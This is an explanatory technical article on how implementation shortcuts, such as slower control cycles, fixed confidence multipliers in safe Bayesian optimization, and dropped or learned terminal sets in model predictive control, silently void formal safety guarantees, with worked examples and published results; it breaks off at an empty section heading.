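# When engineering shortcuts silently void the formal guarantees of a safety mechanism

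## What a formal guarantee promises and when it stops applying

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a mechanism has a stated property whenever listed assumptions hold. Engineers want such guarantees for car and train controllers, operating-system kernels, encryption libraries and some machine-learning methods, because testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. The mechanism they build seldom exactly matches the one in the proof, because they change it to run on a real processor, within a time limit and alongside existing tools. Most of these changes, called shortcuts here, do no harm, but some make false an assumption the proof relies on. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the mechanism they built.

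*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, uses binary search as an example. Binary search finds an item in a list by repeatedly halving the list, and it always succeeds if the list is sorted. On an unsorted list it may miss an item that is there, even though the proof is correct. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper on checking proofs while a system runs, makes the same point more generally. A proof of "if A, then P" remains valid when the world changes, so losing the guarantee may mean only that A no longer holds.

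### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has five parts: a specification, a model, assumptions, a proof and a trusted base.

The specification states precisely what the system will do, and it can be narrower than what people want. Computer Things describes proofs about leftpad, a tiny function that pads text to a given width. The proofs concern the text's length as the program counts it, but users care about its width on the screen. The two differ for some Unicode characters, so versions with a valid proof still misalign their output.

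*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding AI agents to proved commitments, points out that a proof relates a system to a model, never the model to the world. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a bad one can make a theorem worthless. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for a theorem prover that handles software and physical motion together, shows a cruise control that provably never exceeds its set speed. The same proof works for a controller that always accelerates, because the model contains no motion above the set speed and so the controller's choices make no difference.

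An assumption is a condition that the proof uses but does not establish, for instance that the brakes deliver at least a certain deceleration. The assumptions must be consistent, because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions and the proof then guarantees nothing.

The proof is the chain of steps from the assumptions to the specification. Errors in these steps are rare when a computer checks them. Computer Things lists two ways they can still occur: the checking program has a bug, or someone forgot to replace a temporary placeholder that the program accepts without proof.

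The trusted base is everything that a proof relies on but does not prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and a prover checked, includes in its list the compiler, the operating system's source of random numbers and the human review of the specification. The compiler is unverified, so a bug in it could break a guarantee that holds for the source code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) has a similar list and adds that callers must respect the verified code's preconditions. Its theorems cover correct results and freedom from one kind of crash, but not secrets that leak through timing. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of checking tools for zero-knowledge proofs (protocols that convince someone of a fact without revealing the secret behind it), also puts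 the theorem's wording in the trusted base. A checker will accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem. Two products described as "verified" can therefore have very different trusted bases.

### A car that checks for obstacles

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s². Every 0.1 s, its controller measures the gap to a stationary obstacle and decides whether to carry on or brake. Braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2×6) = 33.3 m. If the controller carries on, the car could travel another 20×0.1 = 2 m before the next decision, so it may carry on only when the gap is at least 35.3 m.

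Quesel and colleagues prove a general version for a car that approaches a stop sign. Write v for the speed, B for the braking rate, A for the highest acceleration and ε for the longest time between two decisions. The car may accelerate if the distance to the sign is at least

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A = 0 this is v²/(2B) + εv, the sum in the example. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every round of the control loop preserves. Here it is that the car can still stop before the sign. Braking preserves the invariant, but driving on preserves it only because the car can travel at most εv before the controller runs again. This is the step that uses the assumption about ε. The controller can run more often than ε requires, since the proof needs only an upper limit on the time between runs.

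Now somebody slows the check to every 0.5 s to save computation. The car can travel 10 m between decisions, so it needs a gap of 43.3 m. If the threshold in the software stays at 35.3 m, the controller still accepts a gap of 36 m. Half a second later the gap is 26 m, the car needs 33.3 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof's braking physics and loop logic are still correct, but the theorem no longer applies to this car because the step that limited travel between decisions to 2 m has failed.

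A change can leave a guarantee intact, void it or weaken it, and the car illustrates each case. With a check every 0.1 s and a threshold of 35.3 m, the guarantee holds. A guarantee is void if its proof no longer applies to what the engineers built, as happens when the check slows to every 0.5 s and the threshold stays at 35.3 m. A guarantee is weakened if it still holds but with a worse number or a narrower scope. With the slower check, the engineers could raise the threshold to 43.3 m, which is a worse number. They could instead set the threshold at 36 m and limit the car to 18 m/s, which narrows the scope, since 18²/(2×6) + 18×0.5 = 36. Neither repair needs a new proof, because Quesel and colleagues proved their theorem for every value of ε.

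The fourth state is a guarantee that a new proof has restored, and the tutorial contains an example. Its first stop-sign controller reacts at the instant the car reaches the last safe braking point, which is 33.3 m in the example. Quesel and colleagues call such a controller difficult, if not impossible, to build, because its sensor would have to measure continuously. With a sensor that reports ten times a second, the 33.3 m theorem is void. Their second proof, which includes ε, restores the guarantee with 2 m of extra distance. They also warn against patching the first theorem with a fixed safety margin. The extra distance grows with speed (the slower check requires 8 m more at 20 m/s and 12 m more at 30 m/s), so no fixed margin is large enough for every case.

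Models often idealise decisions as instantaneous. *A unified framework for modeling and implementation of hybrid systems* (2015) describes an ice-cream on a factory carousel that the controller should handle at position 3. If the controller takes two time units to react, the ice-cream is already at position 5. Reaction time can also add considerably to stopping distance. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that moves at 2 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s. It needs 1.42 m to stop, whereas braking immediately from 2 m/s would take 1 m.

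A void guarantee does not always lead to an accident. The car that accepts a 36 m gap will still stop in time if the next check happens to come within 0.13 s, or if the tyres grip well enough to brake at 7.7 m/s² instead of 6. The obstacle may also move away. Computer Things adds that people often include assumptions only to make a proof easier, so code can be free of bugs even after an assumption has failed. But the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe that the car is safe in every case it used to cover.

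That is also why the loss can be silent, meaning that nothing in the running system or its documents shows the change. The controller still compares each gap with 35.3 m and records a pass, and the safety file still cites the same theorem. The edit may be one number in a scheduling file that nobody connects with a proof, and ordinary test drives will mostly go well. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor that checks whether the verified model allows the change between successive sensor readings and stops the robot if it does not. If such a monitor also timed the control cycle, it would detect the slower check at once.

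### Guarantees with a probability in them

Many guarantees are only that a property holds "with probability at least 1−δ", where δ is a small permitted failure rate. Interpreting that probability requires knowing what is random. Suppose the obstacle is another car, and nobody knows how hard its driver will brake. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) starts from a sample of lead-car accelerations, called the calibration set. It computes a bound that nearly all of the sample satisfies and uses that bound to restrict the following car.

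Their guarantee contains two probabilities, one inside the other. The inner one is the probability that the car stays safe for a fixed number of steps, given the calibration set that was drawn. The outer one is the probability of drawing a calibration set for which the inner probability is at least the promised level, and it too has a stated minimum. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, find the same two layers in three methods that estimate from data which states a system can reach.

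A weaker kind of guarantee averages over both the calibration set and the test cases, which matters to anyone who calibrates once and then ships the product. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage on average and calibrates on 99 samples. By the formula that Dietrich and colleagues give, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and a little under half of the sets fall short of 90%. The average guarantee still holds, but it does not prove that a particular product reaches 90%.

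The guarantee also requires a large enough sample. Lee and colleagues divide the permitted probability of failure across the steps of the horizon, so a 5% total over ten steps allows about 0.5% per step. At 85% confidence, their theorem then requires roughly 80,000 recorded accelerations. If an engineer calibrates on 10,000 to save time, the guarantee does not apply, even if the car drives well.

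Both papers also assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the future cases. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that 99.97% of 10,000 trials met the safety criterion, compared with the 85% they had required. This is good evidence that the method is cautious when its assumptions hold, but it isn't evidence about traffic. The simulation, like the theorem, treats accelerations as independent, whereas a driver braking hard now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. In cryptography, the probability is usually over random numbers that the system itself draws, so the assumption to worry about is that the random number generator is good.

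### The fine print

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) ask in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* what proofs about software give the people who use it. Much of their evidence comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. In February 2018, Google reported over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", though the project's FAQ explained that the proofs did not guarantee this.

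"Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects" compares a proof's assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy, which a customer may first read after a disaster. Understanding the assumptions beforehand is hard work. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it in two lectures. Some assumptions are never written down. For example, proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, which is false on some real memory chips. This does not refute the proofs, because they are about a model of the system.

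Murray and van Oorschot distinguish between conditions the user can control, expectations about what an attacker can do, and beliefs about the domain, such as that hardware behaves as its manual describes. The proof that seL4 stops information from flowing between separated programs depends on a condition the user can control, which is that device interrupts are off. A user who needs interrupts can't rely on the theorem as it stands, even if that user only wanted to keep the programs' memory apart. They think a weaker theorem about memory is probably "hiding inside" the existing one, but nobody had proved it, so the guarantee is void, though perhaps it could be restored.

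The same proof had a gap in its model. The team had warned in print that the theorem might not cover hardware state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such state on the processor for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another.

The proofs are still valuable, and Murray and van Oorschot agree. Writing a proof uncovers flaws, and the finished proof shows a reviewer where to look. Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project wrote in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves the assumptions to examine. Murray and van Oorschot leave open whether all of that value is lost when one assumption in a long list fails. They expect some of it to remain, but they know of no way to measure how much. The braking car example suggests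 that much depends on where the proof uses the assumption. The cycle time enters that proof at one visible step, so anyone can recompute the distance. With the seL4 interrupts, even experts could not tell which results still held without attempting a new proof.

Users and regulators often encounter a theorem as one piece of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety-critical industries developed safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines their use for the most advanced AI systems.

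## Guessed constants in place of computed error bounds

Engineers can calculate a safe gap for the braking car because they have a formula for how it brakes. For many machines, nobody has such a formula. A drone's controller, for example, has adjustable numbers called gains that determine how sharply it corrects an error, and some gains make the drone crash. Engineers usually find good gains by flying the drone with different ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that automates this search and tries only settings it can show are safe. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible.

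### One round of SafeOpt

The machine's true performance at setting x is f(x). A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. Each trial returns f(x) plus measurement noise. The engineer supplies h, at least one setting known to be safe, and a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast f can change from one setting to the next. Each round has four steps.

1. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to all the measurements so far. This statistical model gives every setting, tried or untried, an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past trials and large far from them. A formula called the kernel expresses how similar the performance at two settings should be.
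2. It forms the interval μ ± βσ at each setting, where β is a multiplier.
3. It works out which settings are safe from the lower ends of the intervals. If the lower end at a safe setting is ℓ, every setting within a distance (ℓ − h)/L is safe too, because f cannot fall faster than L allows.
4. It picks out the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, tries the one with the widest interval, and adds the result to the data.

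Many later versions leave out L and accept a setting if the lower end of its own interval, μ − βσ, is at least h. Suppose h = 10 and an untried setting has μ = 14 and σ = 1.5. The lower end is 11 if β = 2, so the setting is run on the machine, but it is 8 if β = 4, so the setting is rejected.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe. They also proved that SafeOpt eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. To prove safety, they first showed that, with probability at least 1−δ, f lies inside its interval at every setting in every round. They then showed that, when this holds, any setting that passes the test in step 3 is safe. The probability comes from the measurement noise, since the machine itself is fixed. The first step of the proof requires a large enough β.

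### What a valid β contains

The 2015 formula gives very large values. Even if the term for the kernel's complexity were only 1, a permitted failure probability of 1% would require a multiplier of more than 170 in the first round. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a much smaller one, which they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. After t measurements it is

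β = B + (R/√λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the chosen kernel. R is the noise level, which for normally distributed noise is its standard deviation, and λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. K is a t-by-t table of kernel values for every pair of settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix of the same size. The determinant term measures how much information the trials could have provided about f. It grows as trials accumulate, and faster when they are far apart than when they repeat each other. δ is the permitted probability of failure over the whole run, so a smaller δ widens the intervals.

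If λ equals the true noise variance, the factor R/√λ is 1. With δ = 0.01, the square root is 3.0 before the first trial. For a function with norm 10, β therefore starts at 13 and increases from there.

### Why implementers chose 2, 3 or 4

Wide intervals are safe, but they can stop the search because SafeOpt can't continue if no setting beyond the starting point passes the test. The older formulas also contain the maximum information gain, which is awkward to compute. Implementers therefore fixed β at a small number. Fiedler and colleagues list published versions that use 2, 3 and 4, and as far as they know, every earlier implementation relied on a similar rule of thumb.

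In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits at once and proved a theorem for the extended version. In a section on practical implementation, they warn that their changes give up some of the theoretical guarantees. They write that a constant β roughly bounds the probability of failure in each round instead of over all rounds. But in the abstract they promise safety with high probability and do not mention the change.

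The risk of an unsafe trial is much larger over all rounds than in one round. Suppose the Gaussian process describes the machine perfectly and the lower end of a setting's confidence interval, with β = 2, is exactly at the safety threshold. The setting then has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of such settings would have about an even chance of including an unsafe one.

With a constant β, the first step of the proof no longer holds, though the second is still correct. No theorem shows that, with probability 1−δ, f stays within μ ± 2σ everywhere and throughout the run. In the example above, the square root alone is greater than 2, so the formula could not justify using 2 for any function, however smooth. The guarantee is void, but the program's output does not show this, because the software still draws intervals and lists settings as safe.

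### How often the intervals failed

An error bound may still hold in practice when its guarantee is void, so Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the bound fails with β = 2. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the whole function lay inside μ ± 2σ. On average, the function left the interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

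That spread matters more than the average. If every function had failed at the same rate of 27%, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 45. The measured figure is close to 4,450, which is about the largest possible with an average of 2,727 and would occur only if each function failed either always or never. For many functions β = 2 must have been nearly always adequate, while for a sizeable minority it nearly always failed. An engineer with one machine does not know which group it belongs to, and few machines have a risk near 27%.

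The design may account for part of the spread, because the measurements came from the range 0 to 1 but the check covered −2 to 2. Far from any data, the interval is 0 ± 2, so a function that rises above 2 there falls outside it regardless of the measurements.

A function can leave its interval without causing harm, because harm occurs only if SafeOpt tries a setting where f is below the threshold. In the second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself. With β = 2, it broke the safety limit in an average of 3.95% of runs across 100 functions, and in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. They then computed β from the formula with δ = 0.01, a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt, which did not break the limit in any run on any of the 100 functions.

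### The norm that engineers cannot derive

Real-β-SafeOpt restores the proof, but only if the user knows B, the bound on the function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues could supply the exact norm in their experiment because they had constructed the functions. When they entered 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the limit, even with the valid formula.

An engineer with a real machine has no comparable way to find the norm. If f is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is the double sum Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), but the engineer does not know the weights αᵢ. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Exact measurements give only a lower bound, because the smoothest curve through them has a norm no larger than that of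 f. A narrow dip in f between two trials would raise its norm without appearing in the data.

Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem. With B = 20, twice the true norm, exploration never started in 68% of runs, compared with 30% at the true value. Nobody can relate B to the machine, so it is also unclear what value would count as very large. The kernel must be correct too. Violations returned when Fiedler and colleagues set the Gaussian process's length scale, the distance over which f is assumed to vary, to four times its true value.

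### Resting safety on a slope instead

Their second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. It needs the Lipschitz bound L, which the original SafeOpt already assumed, and a number E that the noise never exceeds. If a trial at x gave the measurement y, a new setting x′ counts as safe when

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

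The proof has two steps. The noise is at most E, so the true value f(x) is at least y − E. Moving to x′ can lower f by at most L times the distance, so f(x′) is at least h. For example, if a trial scores 5.0, the noise is at most 0.2, f changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the threshold is 4, then every setting within 0.4 units is safe.

This guarantee has no δ, so LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting if the two bounds are right. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor β can waste trials but cannot cause a violation, and engineers can tune β freely. The table gives Fiedler and colleagues' results for all 100 functions. Final performance is the score of the setting the algorithm recommends, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible score.

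| Version | Exploration never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

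LoSBO loses the other half of the original theorem, the guarantee that SafeOpt approaches the best reachable setting. The proof depends on the link between the Gaussian process and the safe set, which LoSBO removes. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are functions on which LoSBO would fail to explore properly, though they found none in their tests.

The results also make LoSBO look somewhat better than it would in practice, because its slope bound came from the true function. Fiedler and colleagues measured the steepest slope on a fine grid and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. If L is too low, LoSBO's guarantee is void as well. LoSBO's advantage is that engineers can debate whether a slope bound is reasonable. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a short version for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest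 deriving the bound from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge each case.

### The case for keeping the constants

The main defence of a constant β is that it has worked. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two controller gains on a real quadrotor drone with the multiplier set to 2. They deliberately searched a range that included gains certain to cause a crash. In 30 experiments, the algorithm tried no unsafe settings and found a controller that responded smoothly and fast. Other groups have reported similar successes, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can be a useful rule of thumb.

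They answer that SafeOpt is meant for hard safety limits, where even one violation is unacceptable. Finding a good constant takes trials, and in such a setting those trials might break the machine or hurt the patient. If an engineer first tunes β by trial and error and then runs SafeOpt, the whole procedure is a different algorithm, and the theorem does not cover the tuning phase. Where a few crashes are tolerable, they recommend methods designed for that case.

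The answer is convincing for hard limits, since thirty safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per flight. Success on one machine is also weak evidence for the next, because the simulated functions differed sharply in whether β = 2 suited them. A constant is still a reasonable choice for a cheap drone over a soft floor, provided that nobody claims the theorem's guarantee for it.

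*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most applications of safe methods still use a constant β, on the grounds that this at least produces cautious behaviour. The review, which shares two authors with the LoSBO paper, describes a LoSBO-type method for tuning steering control in cars, but acknowledges that a Lipschitz bound is not trivial to obtain either. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also notes that most algorithms fix β, which leaves their guarantees without practical value.

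### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that LoSBO replaces one unknown with two. Engineers know neither the noise bound nor the Lipschitz bound, they argue, and the Lipschitz bound is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Their algorithm still uses the norm but estimates it during the run. In each round it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes their norms and takes a value near the top of the list as B. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low in two cases (1%), well within the 10% their settings allowed. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

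The theorem behind this method assumes that the norm of the real f comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to sampling from nature's distribution, which nobody can do. The engineer no longer guesses a number, but the guarantee now depends on whether the random functions resemble the real f.

Papers from 2026 still treat the norm as an open problem. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) mentions the common shortcut of multiplying the fitted curve's norm by a safety factor. Since the fitted curve's norm is only a lower bound on the true norm, no particular factor is certain to be enough. A valid bound can also be too loose to be very useful. When *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared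 several error bounds in a simulated control task, the Abbasi-Yadkori bound, which Real-β-SafeOpt relies on, had the lowest success rate.

Tokmak and Fiedler have since worked on the problem together, with Wenzel. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), they fit curves to increasingly dense sets of measurements and extrapolate from how the curves' norms level off. The estimates were very accurate where the true norm could be calculated, but one intended upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The three describe the method as to some extent heuristic for any finite number of measurements. It also requires noise-free measurements on a dense grid where every point is safe to try. An engineer who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation can meet these requirements, because the slow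 controller can be evaluated on a computer as often as necessary. But a SafeOpt user has only noisy trials on a real machine and needs the bound before the first trial.

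## Approximate invariant sets in controllers

SafeOpt checks one trial at a time. A controller that runs continuously must also account for future states, because a machine can be within every limit now even though a later violation is already unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time if it is 10 m from a wall.

To keep a system within its limits, control theorists use an invariant set, a set of states that a controller can keep the system inside forever. A state is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the system at one moment. If every state in the set respects the limits and the system starts inside it, the controller can always avoid a violation. No general method computes these sets exactly for systems with nonlinear equations of motion, which most robots have. Engineers therefore use approximations,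 which the standard proofs do not cover.

### An example with one number

Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, use a very small unstable system:

x′ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes and u is the controller's push. Without a push, x moves away from zero, faster the further it gets. Suppose the system is safe as long as |x| ≤ 2.

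The largest invariant set is |x| ≤ 1. At x = 1, a full correction of −1 just holds the system still. Above 1, x′ is at least x − 1, which is positive, so x grows whatever the controller does. If x starts at 1.2 and the controller applies full correction, x(t) = 1 + 0.2eᵗ, which reaches 1.54 after one second and passes 2 at 1.61 s.

A one-second simulation test would therefore accept an unsafe start. A longer test would catch this one, but no fixed length is enough for every unsafe start, because a start at 1 + d takes ln(1/d) seconds to reach the limit. A start at 1.001, for example, takes 6.9 s.

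A control barrier function describes an invariant set by a formula that engineers can check state by state. It is a function B that is at least zero inside the set and negative at every state that breaks a limit. At each state in the set, some permitted input must satisfy

(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set B is zero, so the condition prevents B from falling and the state cannot cross. Further inside, B may fall, but only slowly near the edge. In the example, B = 1 − x² passes, since the best input changes B at the rate 2|x|(1 − |x|), which is never negative when |x| ≤ 1. B = 4 − x², which describes the safety limit itself, fails, because at x = 2 the best achievable rate is −4.

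### Why the last planned state matters

Model predictive control uses invariant sets differently. At every time step, the controller measures the state, plans the next N inputs to minimise a cost without breaking any limit, and applies only the first input. Safety requires recursive feasibility, meaning that if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) sets out the usual argument, which requires the last planned state to lie in a chosen terminal set.

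1. At some step, the solver finds a plan that respects every limit and ends in the terminal set.
2. The controller applies the first input. If the model is exact, the system moves to the second state of the plan.
3. The rest of the old plan is still valid from there, but it is one step too short.
4. The old plan ended in the terminal set. If that set is invariant, some permitted input keeps the system in the set for one more step, and adding this input completes the new plan.
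5. The new planning problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

Only step 4 uses invariance, and without it nothing guarantees that the plan can be extended.

If the controller in the small system acts every 0.69 s and holds the input u constant in between, the next value of x is 2x + u, and the largest invariant set is still |x| ≤ 1. A controller that plans two steps ahead with no terminal set finds the plan 1.4, 1.8 from x = 1.2, which respects the limit of 2. One step later x is 1.4, and the best available plan is 1.8, 2.6. This exceeds the limit, so the solver has no solution, and no sequence of inputs can keep x within it. With |x| ≤ 1 as the terminal set, the solver would have found no plan from 1.2, and the engineers would have known about the problem before switching the machine on.

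### Dropping the terminal set

Since a terminal set is hard to compute, many controllers leave it out and plan further ahead instead. In the example, a plan of N steps exists from any start up to 1 + 1/2ᴺ, which is 1.25 for two steps and about 1.001 for ten. Longer plans therefore shrink the range of unsafe starts that the controller accepts but never eliminate it. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, add that even where a long enough plan is sufficient in theory, engineers generally don't know how long it must be, and computing it may take too long.

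An alternative that takes little computation is to require every plan to end with the machine at rest. States of rest form an invariant set, because the machine can stay where it is. The guarantee then holds, but from fewer starting states, because the machine must be able to stop within the planned time.

Other proofs replace the terminal set with different assumptions. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In 2006 Limón and colleagues dropped the terminal constraint but kept a specially designed cost on the last state, and their proof covers only certain starting states. Grüne's 2012 proof needs no such cost, but the set of all states within the limits must be invariant, which is very hard to ensure. (In the example it is not, since the limit is 2 and the invariant set ends at 1.) If invariance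 holds only near the target, the proof still works for plans that are long enough and start in a restricted region. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann removed this local requirement in 2014, though their plans typically have to be very long. Köhler and Allgöwer's 2021 proof allows shorter plans but requires a known controller that stabilises the system near the target.

Perez and colleagues' own method plans N steps at the normal cost, followed by a tail of M steps whose cost is multiplied by a weight λ. The region Ω around the target consists of the states from which the best M-step plan costs at most β. The proof assumes that inside Ω this best cost falls at every step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost, that λ is at least 1/α, and that every step taken outside Ω costs at least d. The guarantee covers every starting state whose best total cost is at most Nd + λβ.

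The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best plan is still outside Ω after N steps. Then it was never inside, because from any state in Ω, staying there would have had a lower cost. So each of the N steps adds at least d to the cost, and the weighted tail adds more than λβ. The total exceeds Nd + λβ, which contradicts the assumption about the start. The plan must therefore be inside Ω after N steps, although no constraint in the software requires it. Ω is itself invariant, so the usual argument can continue from there.

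The invariant set is thus now part of the analysis rather than the software. An engineer who deletes the terminal set from an ordinary controller can cite this theorem only after adding the weighted tail, establishing α, β and d, and checking the cost of the starting state. The cost check is needed because the existence of a plan does not show that the starting state is safe. In Perez and colleagues' example, a linear system with two state variables, plans of 10 + 6 steps were enough, and raising λ from 1.3 to 10,000 enlarged the certified region considerably.

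The new proof also depends more on the solver. Fink's argument holds for any plan that respects the constraints, even a poor one, but the contradiction above requires the optimal plan. For a nonlinear machine, a solver that stops early or finds only a locally optimal plan could void the guarantee.

### Learning the set from samples

Another common shortcut is to keep the terminal set but learn an approximation of it. Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data for a robot arm. For any joint positions, the network estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm can stop without breaking a limit. They reduced this estimate by a safety margin so that the learned set would lie inside the true one.

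A cautiously chosen part of an invariant set need not be invariant. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s between 100 m and 110 m from a wall is safe, because it can stop in 33.3 m. But it cannot stay in that 10 m stretch of road, because even with full braking it stops well beyond it. If the terminal set consists of these states, step 4 of the argument fails. The solver may then find no plan even though the car is in no danger, and the theory doesn't cover what the controller should do next. The same thing can happen to the arm if the learned speed limit drops more sharply along the arm's path than the motors can brake.

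Barrier functions can also be learned, but the usual training method does not establish the barrier condition. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* that training often only penalizes the network for violating the condition at sampled states. A low penalty means that violations at those states are rare or small, but the theorem requires that no state in the set violate the condition, sampled or not.

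Even a check of nearly every state can be insufficient. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, study networks built from a standard component called ReLU, which produces functions made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. They give an example with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u. The candidate barrier is B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the set is a diamond. Wherever B has a well-defined slope, some input satisfies the barrier condition. Near the top corner, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the controller must push hard to the left if the state is slightly to the right, and hard to the right if it is slightly to the left. At the corner itself neither push helps, because x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever u is, and the state leaves the diamond. The corners make up a negligible fraction of the set, so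 random sampling would almost certainly never test one.

### Softening the constraint

When the terminal set is not invariant, the planning problem can suddenly have no solution, which leaves the controller without a plan. A common remedy is to replace the terminal constraint with a large penalty, so the solver can return a plan that ends outside the set.

With a large enough penalty of the right form, the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. The two differ when the original has none. In the small example, the hard constraint |x| ≤ 1 produces an error at x = 1.2. The softened constraint produces the plan 1.4, 1.8 with a large objective value, and the controller continues towards the limit without the warning that the error would have given.

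Lunardi and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated arm with three joints. They started each controller from the same 100 random positions and set a target very close to the first joint's limit. Each plan covered 35 steps of 5 ms. The table gives the outcomes for safety margins of 2% and 10% on the learned speed limit. A run failed if the arm broke a limit.

| Controller | Completed (either margin) | Stopped safely, 2% / 10% | Failed, 2% / 10% |
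|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | none | 31 / 31 |
| Softened set | 69 | none | 31 / 31 |
| Softened set with safe abort | 70 | 11 / 22 | 19 / 8 |
| Hard set with safe abort | 70 | 8 / 21 | 22 / 9 |
| Receding constraint with safe abort | 77 | 18 / 20 | 5 / 3 |

The softened terminal set worked no better than having none. In one run that Lunardi and colleagues describe, the planned final state left the learned set after a few steps. The controller with the softened set continued, and the joint hit its limit after about 0.4 s. From the same start, the version that could abort used this departure as an alarm, much as a run-time monitor would, and brought the arm to rest.

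### What the safe abort restores

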